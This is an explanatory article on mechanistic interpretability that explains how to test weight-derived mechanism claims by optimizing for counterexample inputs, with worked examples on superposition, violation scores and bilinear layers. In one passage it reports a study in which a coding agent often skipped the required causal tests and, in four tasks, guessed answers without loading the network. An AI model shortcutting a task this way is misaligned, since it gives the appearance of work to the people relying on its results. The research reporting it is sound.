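# Testing mechanism claims read from neural network weights by searching for inputs that violate them

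## Reading mechanisms from weights, and the idea of an adversarial input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In most of this work, researchers run the network on many inputs, record what happens inside it and look for patterns. A smaller body of work infers what some part of the network computes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Such an inference is a *weight-derived mechanism claim*, for example "this part of the digit classifier raises the score for 5 when there is a horizontal stroke at the top". The claim isn't limited to a particular dataset, so it seems to cover every input the network could receive. This makes it easy to refute in principle, because a single input on which that part does something else shows that the claim, as stated, is false. A computer can search for such an input by optimization.

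### The basic vocabulary

A neural network is a series of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of *weights*, adds constants called *biases*, and usually applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A single unit, or neuron, computes ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the incoming list, w is the unit's weights and b is its bias. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the numbers a layer produces, called its *activations*, depend on the input.

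A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For example, a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1 is a neuron that activates on curves at a particular angle (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020, *Curve Detectors*). According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

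A *circuit* is a set of features or neurons, and the weights connecting them, that together do an identifiable job. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues traced how line and edge neurons feed the curve detectors, then used the same ideas to build an imitation by hand.

To *ablate* part of a network is to remove it, often by setting it to zero, and see what changes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablate one weight at a time in a language model and record which texts its predictions change on.

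Researchers often use two tools to find features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and found a feature that activates on words like "not" and "never" and makes words like "good" more likely to come next. A *transcoder* is built similarly, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to a one-layer model. One of those features responds to Chinese text and makes Chinese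 characters more likely to come next.

Both tools learn from activations on a dataset, and the choice of dataset affects which features they find. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had one.

### Superposition and interference

These tools exist because single neurons are usually hard to interpret. In practice, many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an "ideal" classifier in which each neuron would instead fire for only one thing, such as the color red or a left-facing curve.

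The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features must use directions that are only close to perpendicular. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one input. The smallest example in *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features in two dimensions. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the trained network arranges the five directions as a pentagon.

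This arrangement causes *interference*. Neighboring arms of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbors, even when neither is present. A negative bias followed by ReLU can remove overlaps of that size. This works well on ordinary inputs, where few features are active together, but fails when someone chooses the input to exploit the interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an input can activate many interfering features slightly, all pushing the same way, until their sum overwhelms the bias.

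In their toy models, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability to inputs of this kind, and training against them reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could show only that robust training lowers a proxy for superposition. The evidence for a causal link is therefore fairly solid in toy models and suggestive in larger ones.

Interference also affects the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a preliminary note, explains that when the features on both sides of a connection are in superposition, the weights between them are too. Anyone who tries to read mechanisms from the effective weights between features will therefore find many connections that transmit a signal but serve no purpose and often make the network slightly worse.

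### Claims from data and claims from weights

Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and writing down what they have in common as a *label*, such as "curves", "French text" or "bird heads". Plausible labels are easy to produce this way. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most activate single units with those that most activate random combinations of units, and found that the random combinations gave image sets that looked just as coherent. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar problem in the language model BERT, where human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

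Even a correct label of this sort covers only inputs that resemble the data. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that such analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain", where the *domain* is the set of inputs over which a claim is supposed to hold. The same limit applies to some claims about weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of the weights in their sparse models have a single short description of when they matter, and they check each description on held-out text. This work is careful, but it describes behavior on a distribution of text.

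A claim about a mechanism can instead be derived from the weights. Pearce and colleagues took a digit classifier whose middle layer has an especially simple form and computed which input patterns raise or lower the score for each digit, without running any images through the network. In this case, the full set of patterns is mathematically equivalent to the layer, so it describes the layer's response to a handwritten 5, a photograph of a dog and random static equally well. The weights don't change with the input, and together with the fixed nonlinearities they determine the whole function.

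That is why such claims appear universal. They may not be, because people nearly always simplify the weights when they state a claim about them. They keep the few largest terms and drop hundreds of small ones, replace a pattern of numbers with a phrase such as "top stroke of a 5", or read one path through the network and leave out the others.

Turner and colleagues show how reading a single path can lead to a false conclusion about a model. Their model reads text in fragments called tokens. On the direct path from the input token "IN" to the next-token prediction, the largest weight points to "utions". This path adds to the score for "utions" in every context, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model completes "IN" with "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training text, and in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the other paths cancel the effect and the model correctly predicts "E".

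The other example is a feature that activates on line breaks in computer code but could be mistaken for a position detector, because its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving something close to a constant.

Some weight-based methods therefore include a small check. WeightLens, from *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), uses weights to propose tokens that should activate a feature, then runs the model and discards any that fail to activate it. This check removes wrong proposals but does not search for inputs outside the list that also activate the feature.

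A claim read from a language model's weights usually depends partly on data too. Turner and colleagues take their features from a transcoder, and Pearce and colleagues need output directions from sparse autoencoders for deeper models. In both cases the connections come from the weights, but the features or directions they connect come partly from data. An input can expose a fault in either part.

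### Adversarial examples

Optimizing an input to make a network fail is an older idea than most of this work. Szegedy and colleagues used an optimizer to look for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The changes they found were nearly invisible, yet the classifier AlexNet labeled several altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs *adversarial examples*. Here, *adversarial input* more broadly means any input that someone chose or optimized to produce a failure, whether or not it looks natural.

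The comparison with random noise is more informative than the ostrich examples. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, optimized changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel cut the network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why adversarial inputs exist. Suppose a unit computes w·x, and each of the n input numbers can change by at most ε. The output rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. For a digit image n is 784, so with ε = 0.25 the output rises by 196m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions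 cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is only about 7m. The unit is just computing a weighted sum, and the rise is large because the many small changes are all chosen to match the signs of the weights.

For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, this recipe gives the exact worst case directly from the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits and 99% of the altered ones. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village that is convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as a fake elsewhere.

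### Average case, worst case and what one input can prove

Both error rates accurately describe the same classifier. The 1.6% is its *average-case* error, measured on digits drawn from the usual source, and the 99% is its *worst-case* error, measured after making the most damaging change to each digit within a limit.

The same distinction applies to explanations. The claim behind an explanation gives a *simplified model*, a smaller function that is supposed to match what part of a network computes. On input x, that part of the network computes f(x) and the simplified model predicts g(x). Average-case agreement means that |f(x) − g(x)| is small on average over inputs from some dataset. Worst-case agreement means that the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| anywhere in the domain is small. Worst-case agreement implies average-case agreement on any dataset inside the domain, but the reverse is not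 true, because a huge mismatch on very rare inputs barely changes the average.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in natural images but to an unrelated pattern, such as a donut, in images made by optimization. When they altered the whole final layer of InceptionV1 in this way, its accuracy on natural images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A description of the unit based on photographs would have passed nearly any test that used more photographs. Because they deliberately built the network to behave this way, the result doesn't show how often trained networks do so, but it does show that a description can be accurate on average without being accurate in the worst case.

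A weight-derived claim with no stated restriction is a worst-case claim, meaning that the part behaves as claimed on every input in the domain. One *counterexample*, an input in the domain where the mismatch is larger than the claim allows, refutes it. Successful tests don't prove it unless they cover the entire domain. Even with pixels that are only black or white, there are about 10^236 possible images of the size used for handwritten digits, while the standard training set has 60,000. Testing more ordinary digits improves the estimate of the average mismatch but leaves almost all of the possible images untested. Optimization helps by searching for inputs where the mismatch is largest. If it finds no counterexample, the claim is still unproved, since the optimizer may have missed one. Proving the claim takes a mathematical argument that covers all the inputs at once.

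Cammarata and colleagues supported the label "curve detector" with a lot of evidence: one of them sorted more than 800 images by hand, they drew synthetic curves that drove the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and every time they optimized an image to activate a curve neuron as strongly as possible, they got curves. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and they suspected that worse exploits exist among the full set of possible pixel values. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar problem for neurons labeled from their top images. A "bird head" neuron fired on altered images that contained no bird but that the network misclassified as birds. Because that label came from data, it implied little about altered images, but a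 claim read from weights, with no limit on its domain, would have implied that the neuron could not fire on them.

Suppose someone reads the curve unit's weights and concludes that it activates only when a curve is present. A second researcher starts from random static and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation, while penalizing anything curved. The search ends with a speckled image in which nobody can find a curve, yet the unit responds as strongly as it does to a clean arc. (This example is hypothetical; Cammarata and colleagues report no such image.) Researchers disagree about how much such a strange image should count against the unit's label. It would still disprove the claim that the unit activates only when a curve is present, although strong activations on ordinary photographs may still usually mean a curve.

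## Turning a mechanism claim into a statement that an input can violate

The claim "the unit detects curves" doesn't specify which images it covers, how strong a response matters, or who decides whether a curve is present. Whether a speckled image refutes the claim depends on these details. Someone has to settle them and express the result as a number to maximize before an optimizer can start.

### The general form

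A claim that a single input can refute has the form

*for every x in D, m(x) ≤ τ*

where D is the domain, m(x) measures how far the network and the claim come apart on input x, and τ is the *tolerance*, the largest mismatch that still counts as agreement. The claim is false if some x in D has m(x) > τ, and any such x is a counterexample. The *violation score*, the number a search maximizes, is therefore m itself. If its highest value anywhere in D is at most τ, the claim is true.

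Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give nearly this statement for transcoders. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to the block it replaces if, for every vector in a given set, no coordinate of the two outputs differs by more than δ. The set contains the vectors produced by swapping words in a sentence for synonyms and the points between those vectors, many of which correspond to no actual sentence. They count the transcoder as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", which leaves the reader to choose the tolerance. Transcoders are trained on data, so this isn't a weight-derived claim, but the definition works the same way for a replacement function read from the weights.

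### Violation scores for four kinds of claim

The simplest case is a claim that a simplified model g matches part of a network f. The score is |f(x) − g(x)|, or the largest difference in any coordinate if the output is a list of numbers. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so researchers often use the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

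Testing a claim about a label also requires judging whether the concept is present in the input. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as a set of strings and read it as the claim that the neuron is active if and only if the input belongs to that set. A string violates this claim if it is in the set and the neuron is inactive, or if it is outside the set and the neuron is active. For "active *only* when the concept is present", the score is the activation a(x) on inputs without the concept and zero on all others. For "active *whenever* the concept is present", the score is how far a(x) falls below some required level on inputs with the concept.

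Huang and colleagues checked 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, all from the small group that GPT-4 rated as well explained. On average, the neuron activated on only 64% of the test strings its label covered, and the label covered half of the strings that activated the neuron. These labels were based on activations, but a label based on a weight pattern can fail in the same two ways, though these rates don't show how often it would.

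A claim that a component is idle on some class of inputs means that removing it changes nothing there, so the violation score is the change in the output after the removal. If the claim covers several idle components, it must also specify which combinations can be removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces and trains a second network to estimate which pieces matter at each position in a text. It requires that the pieces rated unimportant can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without much change to the predictions. The violation score is then the largest KL divergence that any permitted removal produces, so a violation consists of an input and an adversarial ablation.

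Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would be a test that is much easier to pass, but it would be misleading. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions, their effects can cancel, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition with one invented component per training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself. This decomposition passes the easier test perfectly, but it is only a lookup table and contains no information about how the model works.

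The remaining kind of claim is that an output depends only on certain internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron. Huang and colleagues test this by replacing values in one run with values from another. Suppose a neuron carries the year Y in the prompt "The year after Y is". A researcher runs the model on 1999, records the neuron's value, and inserts it into a run on 2023. If the answer depends on that neuron alone, the model should continue with 2000 instead of 2024. The score is the mismatch between the output after the replacement and the output on the first prompt, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons they tested played the causal role their labels implied.

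### Exact rewriting, approximation and label

A sentence such as "this part detects the top stroke of a 5" usually combines three things: an exact rewriting of the weights, an approximation that drops the small terms, and a label for what is left. A made-up example shows how they differ.

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 100 pixels, each between 0 and 1, with a weight of 5 on the first pixel and 0.1 on each of the other 99. Its output is exactly 5 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the sum of the others. No input can violate that statement, because it is only algebra. A researcher drops the 99 small terms and claims that the output is within 1 of 5 times the first pixel. Since the first pixel sits where the dot of a lowercase i usually falls, the researcher labels the unit "detects the dot of an i".

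An image with the first pixel dark and all the others lit is a counterexample to the approximation, because the actual output is 9.9 and the approximation gives 0. Each dropped term is tiny, but together they add up to more than the term the researcher kept.

A capital I, drawn as a plain vertical stroke through the first pixel and eight others, gives 5.8. The image refutes the label because it has no dot, but it doesn't refute the approximation, which gives 5 and is therefore within the tolerance.

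The same check works on a real counterexample. It compares the outputs of the network, the exact rewriting and the shortened version on that input. If the exact rewriting differs from the network by more than rounding error, there is a mistake in the algebra or the code. If the shortened version differs from the network by more than τ, the approximation has failed and may need only a few more terms. If the shortened version agrees with the network but the concept is absent, the label is wrong and needs new words or a narrower domain.

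Pearce and colleagues work with all three. An eigendecomposition of the weights gives them a full set of patterns for each digit, and these patterns together are an exact rewriting of the layer. They then keep only a few patterns per digit, which lowers accuracy by about 0.01%, and label some of these, for example as the top stroke of a 5. The accuracy figure is an average over test images, so it supports the approximation on ordinary digits but not on an image that someone designs to activate the dropped patterns.

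Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into 38,912 pieces and a remainder, which contains whatever the pieces fail to capture and makes the sum exact. Leaving out the remainder raises the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. A shortened model that keeps only the pieces with nonzero estimated importance, about 205 at each position, has a loss of 2.94. Some pieces then get labels, and one pair is labeled as detecting "it" followed by a verb like "is". The pieces are parts of the weights, but the importance estimates come from training on text, so a counterexample to the shortened model could reflect a bad estimate for an unfamiliar input.

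An exact match can be uninformative. Ladner and Althoff point out that researchers can patch a transcoder on individual inputs to make it agree with the network. If the patch is the difference f(x) − g(x), recomputed for each x, the patched transcoder agrees with the network everywhere and no input can refute it. But it can't predict the network's output on any input without first running the network on that input.

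### Rewriting a vague claim until it can fail

Researchers were calling for refutable claims before most weight-based interpretability work existed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and they showed how to repair a bad hypothesis, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". Nobody can say what would make this false, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.

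Their next version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak, since the neurons could exist without mattering. A better version predicts that ablating them lowers test accuracy. The strongest predicts that ablating a neuron lowers accuracy on images that contain its feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also includes a rival prediction that if the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons.

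That hypothesis can fail, but no single image refutes it because it concerns average accuracy on a test set. A weight-derived claim with no stated restriction applies to every input, so it has to be worded more precisely.

Take "this part of the classifier detects the top stroke of a 5". "Detects" could mean that the part responds whenever there is such a stroke or only when there is one. Choosing the second gives "the part raises the score for 5 only when there is a horizontal stroke at the top". This can fail, but too easily, because almost any image will raise the score by some trivial amount. It needs a tolerance, for instance half of the part's median contribution on the 5s in the test set. It also needs a domain, say all 28-by-28 grayscale images, and a rule for deciding what counts as a stroke. The result might be:

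*For every 28-by-28 grayscale image in which fewer than two of three people see a roughly horizontal stroke in the upper third, the part adds at most half its median contribution on test-set 5s to the score for 5.*

Now a patch of static that adds 60% of the median refutes the claim if at least two of the three people see no stroke in it. The rewriting has two drawbacks. The claim now depends on data, which is needed to compute the median, even though the mechanism was read from the weights. And three people can't judge an image at every step of an optimization, so the search has to use an automatic substitute for their judgment, and the people check the final images.

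Mechanistic claims often lack this precision. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. They judge that many current interpretations fall short.

### Making agents state refutable hypotheses

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built the demand into an automated procedure. They gave language-model agents 84 small transformers made from short programs, so the true role of each of their 163 components was known. For each component, an agent observes its activations and must then propose a "precise, falsifiable hypothesis" stating what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on and what it contributes downstream. Next, the agent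 plans an intervention, writes down the result it expects, runs the experiment and decides between "support" and "refute".

The agent's instructions include the rule "If the result is ambiguous, prefer refute." When the agent refutes a hypothesis, it must name the part that the result contradicts. It then tries another, up to three in all. If it refutes all three, the system still keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

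The best scores were 79% for assigning components to one of five general roles (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 83% for working out what the whole circuit does (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The agents were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. One author checked the hypotheses for 17 components against the agents' own observations and found nearly all of those from the three proprietary models fully supported. On a scale from 0 to 2 for whether a plan really tests its hypothesis, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24. GPT-5.4 lost much of its advantage because only about half of its code ran without errors.

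One circuit computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An agent correctly described one attention head as computing this running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions. It attends evenly to all earlier positions. One plan for testing this head was to ablate it and see whether the output got worse. That would happen under either account, so the experiment could not have exposed the error.

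Skipping the tests lowered accuracy on the circuit-level question by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without imposing the procedure. It often skipped the tests, performing a causal intervention in only 15 tasks. In four, it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the network. Its overall score on the circuit-level question still matched the structured system's.

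People also found it hard to judge the agents' plans. Two raters who scored the same plans agreed only moderately on whether a plan tested its hypothesis (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but almost perfectly on whether the final description of a task was right (0.96). Newer models will probably write less broken code, but that won't resolve disagreement about what counts as a real test.

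Khan and colleagues supplied the circuits in advance, and the agents formed hypotheses from activations and tested them on ordinary task inputs, without optimizing any input. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about claims derived from weights. However, a loosely worded claim about weights can lead just as easily to a test that cannot fail.

### What else a refutation assumes

Khan and colleagues also tried the procedure on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. An agent proposed that one attention head, L16H1, was a main carrier of the third number, and predicted that removing it would hurt accuracy. Accuracy didn't change, so the agent recorded the claim as refuted. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and removed it together with two other heads that carry the same number. Accuracy fell further than when only the other two were removed. In the researchers'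 own measurements, removing L16H1 with the other two heads already off cut accuracy from 41% to 12%.

The original prediction depended on both the hypothesis and an unstated assumption that no other head would compensate. This is an instance of the Duhem-Quine problem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination".

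A mechanism claim assumes a domain, the set of inputs it covers. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates for exactly these people fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. Only inputs outside that data can show which label is right, and someone defending the label that fails can reply that the claim never covered those inputs, though whether that reply is fair is open to dispute.

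The tolerance can also be wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimizer choose which unimportant pieces to remove, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They think the decomposition should be more robust, but not completely robust, because an optimizer can exploit random interference in circuits that play almost no role in ordinary use. They suggest asking which removals people will realistically perform, and on which inputs. That is sensible for editing a model, but it means no longer claiming to cover every case.

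Testing a label also requires a judge to decide which strings it covers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to help with this. They checked the test sentences manually, found over 95% valid, and removed the invalid ones. Most of the mistakes involved properties such as spelling. Some cases can't be decided until someone sets a rule. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the string "2000" is a counterexample or a correct hit depending on whether "between" includes the endpoints.

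The method of ablation or swapping can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* describes earlier work in which

 inserting activations moved the output through a normally dormant pathway, and not through the part that researchers credited with the effect. The illusion that *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recounts would make a false claim look confirmed. Leavitt and Morcos add that ablating a neuron shows only what happens to a network that trained with the neuron present, which is different from showing that the network needed to learn it.

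Refutation is still possible, but a claim is easy to rescue because its defender can always blame the judge or shrink the domain. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat falsifiability as a condition for any valid mechanistic explanation and add a preference for explanations that are "hard to vary". They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the observed data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. Adding an exception for each new counterexample makes the explanation longer and usually predicts nothing new. The backup hypothesis for L16H1 was a better revision because it predicted the result of an experiment that the agent had not yet run and that could have contradicted it.

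Researchers can also make violations harder to explain away by fixing the domain, tolerance, judge and ablation method before they search, then repeating the test with a different judge or ablation method if they find a violation. Weight-derived claims can require fewer of these choices. To test whether a shortened formula matches the network, researchers compute both on the same input and subtract, which requires no ablation or judgment about concepts. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, they can defend the claim only by disputing the domain, the tolerance or the code. Testing a concept label still requires a judge, and testing a claim that a component is idle still requires choosing an ablation method.

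## Bilinear layers: computing counterexamples directly from the weights

Finding the input on which a shortened formula differs most from the network usually takes an optimizer, and optimizers can get stuck. The digit classifier that Pearce and colleagues studied is an exception because its middle layer is *bilinear*. If the domain is simple enough, a standard calculation on the layer's weights gives that input exactly.

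A clean formula describes how the inputs to a bilinear layer interact, so counterexamples can be computed directly from its weights. Layers with ReLU don't allow this. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) explains that they have no such formula because a small change in the input can switch a ReLU on.

### From weights to patterns

A bilinear layer has two tables of weights, W and V. It multiplies the input x by each table and then multiplies the two resulting lists together:

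*g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)*

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gated layers in most current language models do nearly the same thing, except that they first pass one of the two lists through a nonlinear function. Dropping that function costs little in small models. When Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models on simple stories for equal amounts of time, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337 and the usual gated version 1.336. With equal amounts of data, the gap was wider, 1.337 against 1.321.

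Each entry of g(x) is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs, one using a row of W and the other using the matching row of V. Multiplying them out gives a term xᵢxⱼ for every pair of inputs, and the coefficients of these terms form a square table. The score for a digit is a weighted sum of such entries, so adding their tables with the same weights gives a single table, Q, for that score. The score is the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs, written xᵀQx in matrix notation.

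Q contains some redundancy because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the output. Replacing both coefficients with their average makes Q symmetric without changing any output. For example, a unit whose row is (1, 1) in W and (1, −1) in V computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², which has no interaction between the two inputs. Its raw table has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the nonzero off-diagonal entries could be misread as an interaction. Averaging those entries, −1 and 1, gives 0.

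An *eigenvector* of Q is a direction that Q stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it, so that Qv = λv for some number λ, its *eigenvalue*. A symmetric table with d rows always has d eigenvectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Rewriting the score in terms of them gives

*xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²*

Each eigenvector is a pattern, and vᵢ·x measures how much the input overlaps with it. The layer squares the overlap and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. Because the square is never negative, the eigenvalue's sign determines whether a pattern can raise or lower the score. Each term involves only one pattern, so a researcher can study the patterns one at a time. If the layer has biases, appending a constant 1 to the input brings them into the same formula.

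In the digit classifier, a linear embedding turns the pixels into the layer's input, so each eigenvector corresponds to a fixed pixel pattern that researchers can display as an image. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvalues belong to patterns for the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two belong to patterns for the bottom segment. The patterns with negative eigenvalues mostly look like evidence for another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right.

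### The worst input for a truncated layer

Suppose a layer with three inputs has the diagonal matrix Q = diag(4, 1, −0.5) for one output. The eigenvectors are the three axes, and the output is 4x₁² + x₂² − 0.5x₃². If a researcher keeps only the eigenvalue 4 and claims that the output is 4x₁², the violation score is |x₂² − 0.5x₃²|.

If the domain is all inputs of length 1, the three squares add up to 1, and the mismatch is greatest when x₂² = 1. At (0, 1, 0), for example, the layer outputs 1 and the shortened formula gives 0, so the mismatch is 1. This input is a counterexample to the claim if the tolerance is 0.5. With a tolerance of 1, the claim is true, and the calculation is a *certificate*, a proof that no input in the domain exceeds the tolerance.

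Typical data might never reveal the problem. If the inputs cluster around (0.98, 0.14, 0.14), the layer outputs about 3.85 and the shortened formula is off by only 0.01. Even an input made up entirely of the dropped directions can produce almost no error. At (0, 0.58, 0.82), the two dropped terms have opposite signs and cancel almost exactly.

The same reasoning works for any bilinear layer. On inputs of length 1, the worst mismatch equals the largest dropped eigenvalue, ignoring sign, and its eigenvector is the worst input. On inputs of length r, the worst mismatch is r² times as large. The difference between the scores for 5 and 3 is closer to what decides the classification than either score alone. To find the worst error in that difference, a researcher subtracts one digit's dropped part from the other's and takes the largest eigenvalue of the result.

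The worst input by this calculation may not be a valid image, because pixels lie between 0 and 1 and an eigenvector usually has negative entries. The eigenvalue is still an upper limit on the error, but the largest error on a valid image may be much smaller. Finding that error may again require a search that isn't guaranteed to find it, because maximizing a quadratic formula over a box of pixel values is NP-hard in general.

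Researchers have mostly measured truncation on ordinary data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) kept 10 eigenvectors per digit out of 300 and lost less than 1% accuracy. The largest dropped eigenvalue would be more informative about strange inputs. In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could prove bounds on a layer's output by measuring the weights a circuit leaves out. The diagonal example is a small case of such a proof.

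The terms a researcher drops also matter on ordinary images. Pearce and colleagues examine a badly drawn 5 that activates the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classifies it correctly because the negative patterns suppress 5 much less than the other digits. Someone who described the classifier only by its positive patterns could not explain this answer.

For language models, the approximation looks weaker. Pearce and colleagues derived eigenvectors from the weights for each output feature, though the features themselves came from sparse autoencoders trained on data. For 69% of the features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's activation, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, even on inputs that were not chosen to violate the approximation.

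The correlations also depended heavily on how long the autoencoder had trained. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model's weights were the same throughout. A large mismatch for one of these features could therefore come from a fault in the feature rather than an error in reading the weights.

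### What squaring does to a label

Because the layer squares the overlap, x and −x activate every eigenvector equally. If v·x is 3, then v·(−x) is −3, and both square to 9. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same term. Pearce and colleagues display positive regions of a pattern in blue and negative regions in red, but the colors could be swapped without changing the term.

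This can make a label such as "detects a 3" misleading. Suppose the blue regions of an eigenvector look like a 3. An input that is bright only in those regions activates the eigenvector, but so does an input that is bright only in the red regions, where a 3 has no ink. If both regions are bright, their contributions cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this behavior to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

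In a two-pixel example, let v = (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of 1. A person looking at the pattern might label it "the first pixel is brighter than the second". The input (1, 0) gives 0.5, as expected, but (0, 1) also gives 0.5, which refutes the label. The input (1, 1) gives 0, so a better label is "the two pixels differ", which is what an edge detector responds to. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Pearce and colleagues found that many of the top patterns act as edge detectors, for instance by responding to the gap between trouser legs.

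For images with no negative pixels, −x isn't a valid input, so the problem is less severe than the algebra suggests. It still occurs with real digits. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, one positive pattern for the digit 1 has blue and red parts that match 1s at different slants, so either slant activates it. The network seems to use both signs of the value being squared sensibly, and only the label "a 1 at this slant" is wrong.

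The three images that most strongly activate the pattern with the largest positive eigenvalue for the digit 1 are all 4s. On its own, this pattern makes the network more likely to classify a 4 as a 1. The researchers expect the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel most of this effect. The label "evidence for a 1" would correctly describe how the first pattern affects the score, but not which images activate it. These counterexamples are ordinary test digits, and finding them required no optimization.

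### Recovering a known rule

It is easier to judge whether a label is right when you know what the network learned. Stephen Casper's 2023 challenge to interpretability researchers provided a suitable task. A classifier was trained to mark digit images "True" or "False" by a hidden rule, and contestants had to work out the rule from the trained network. The answer is "True" if the image is very similar to either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's complement, in which every pixel p becomes 1 − p.

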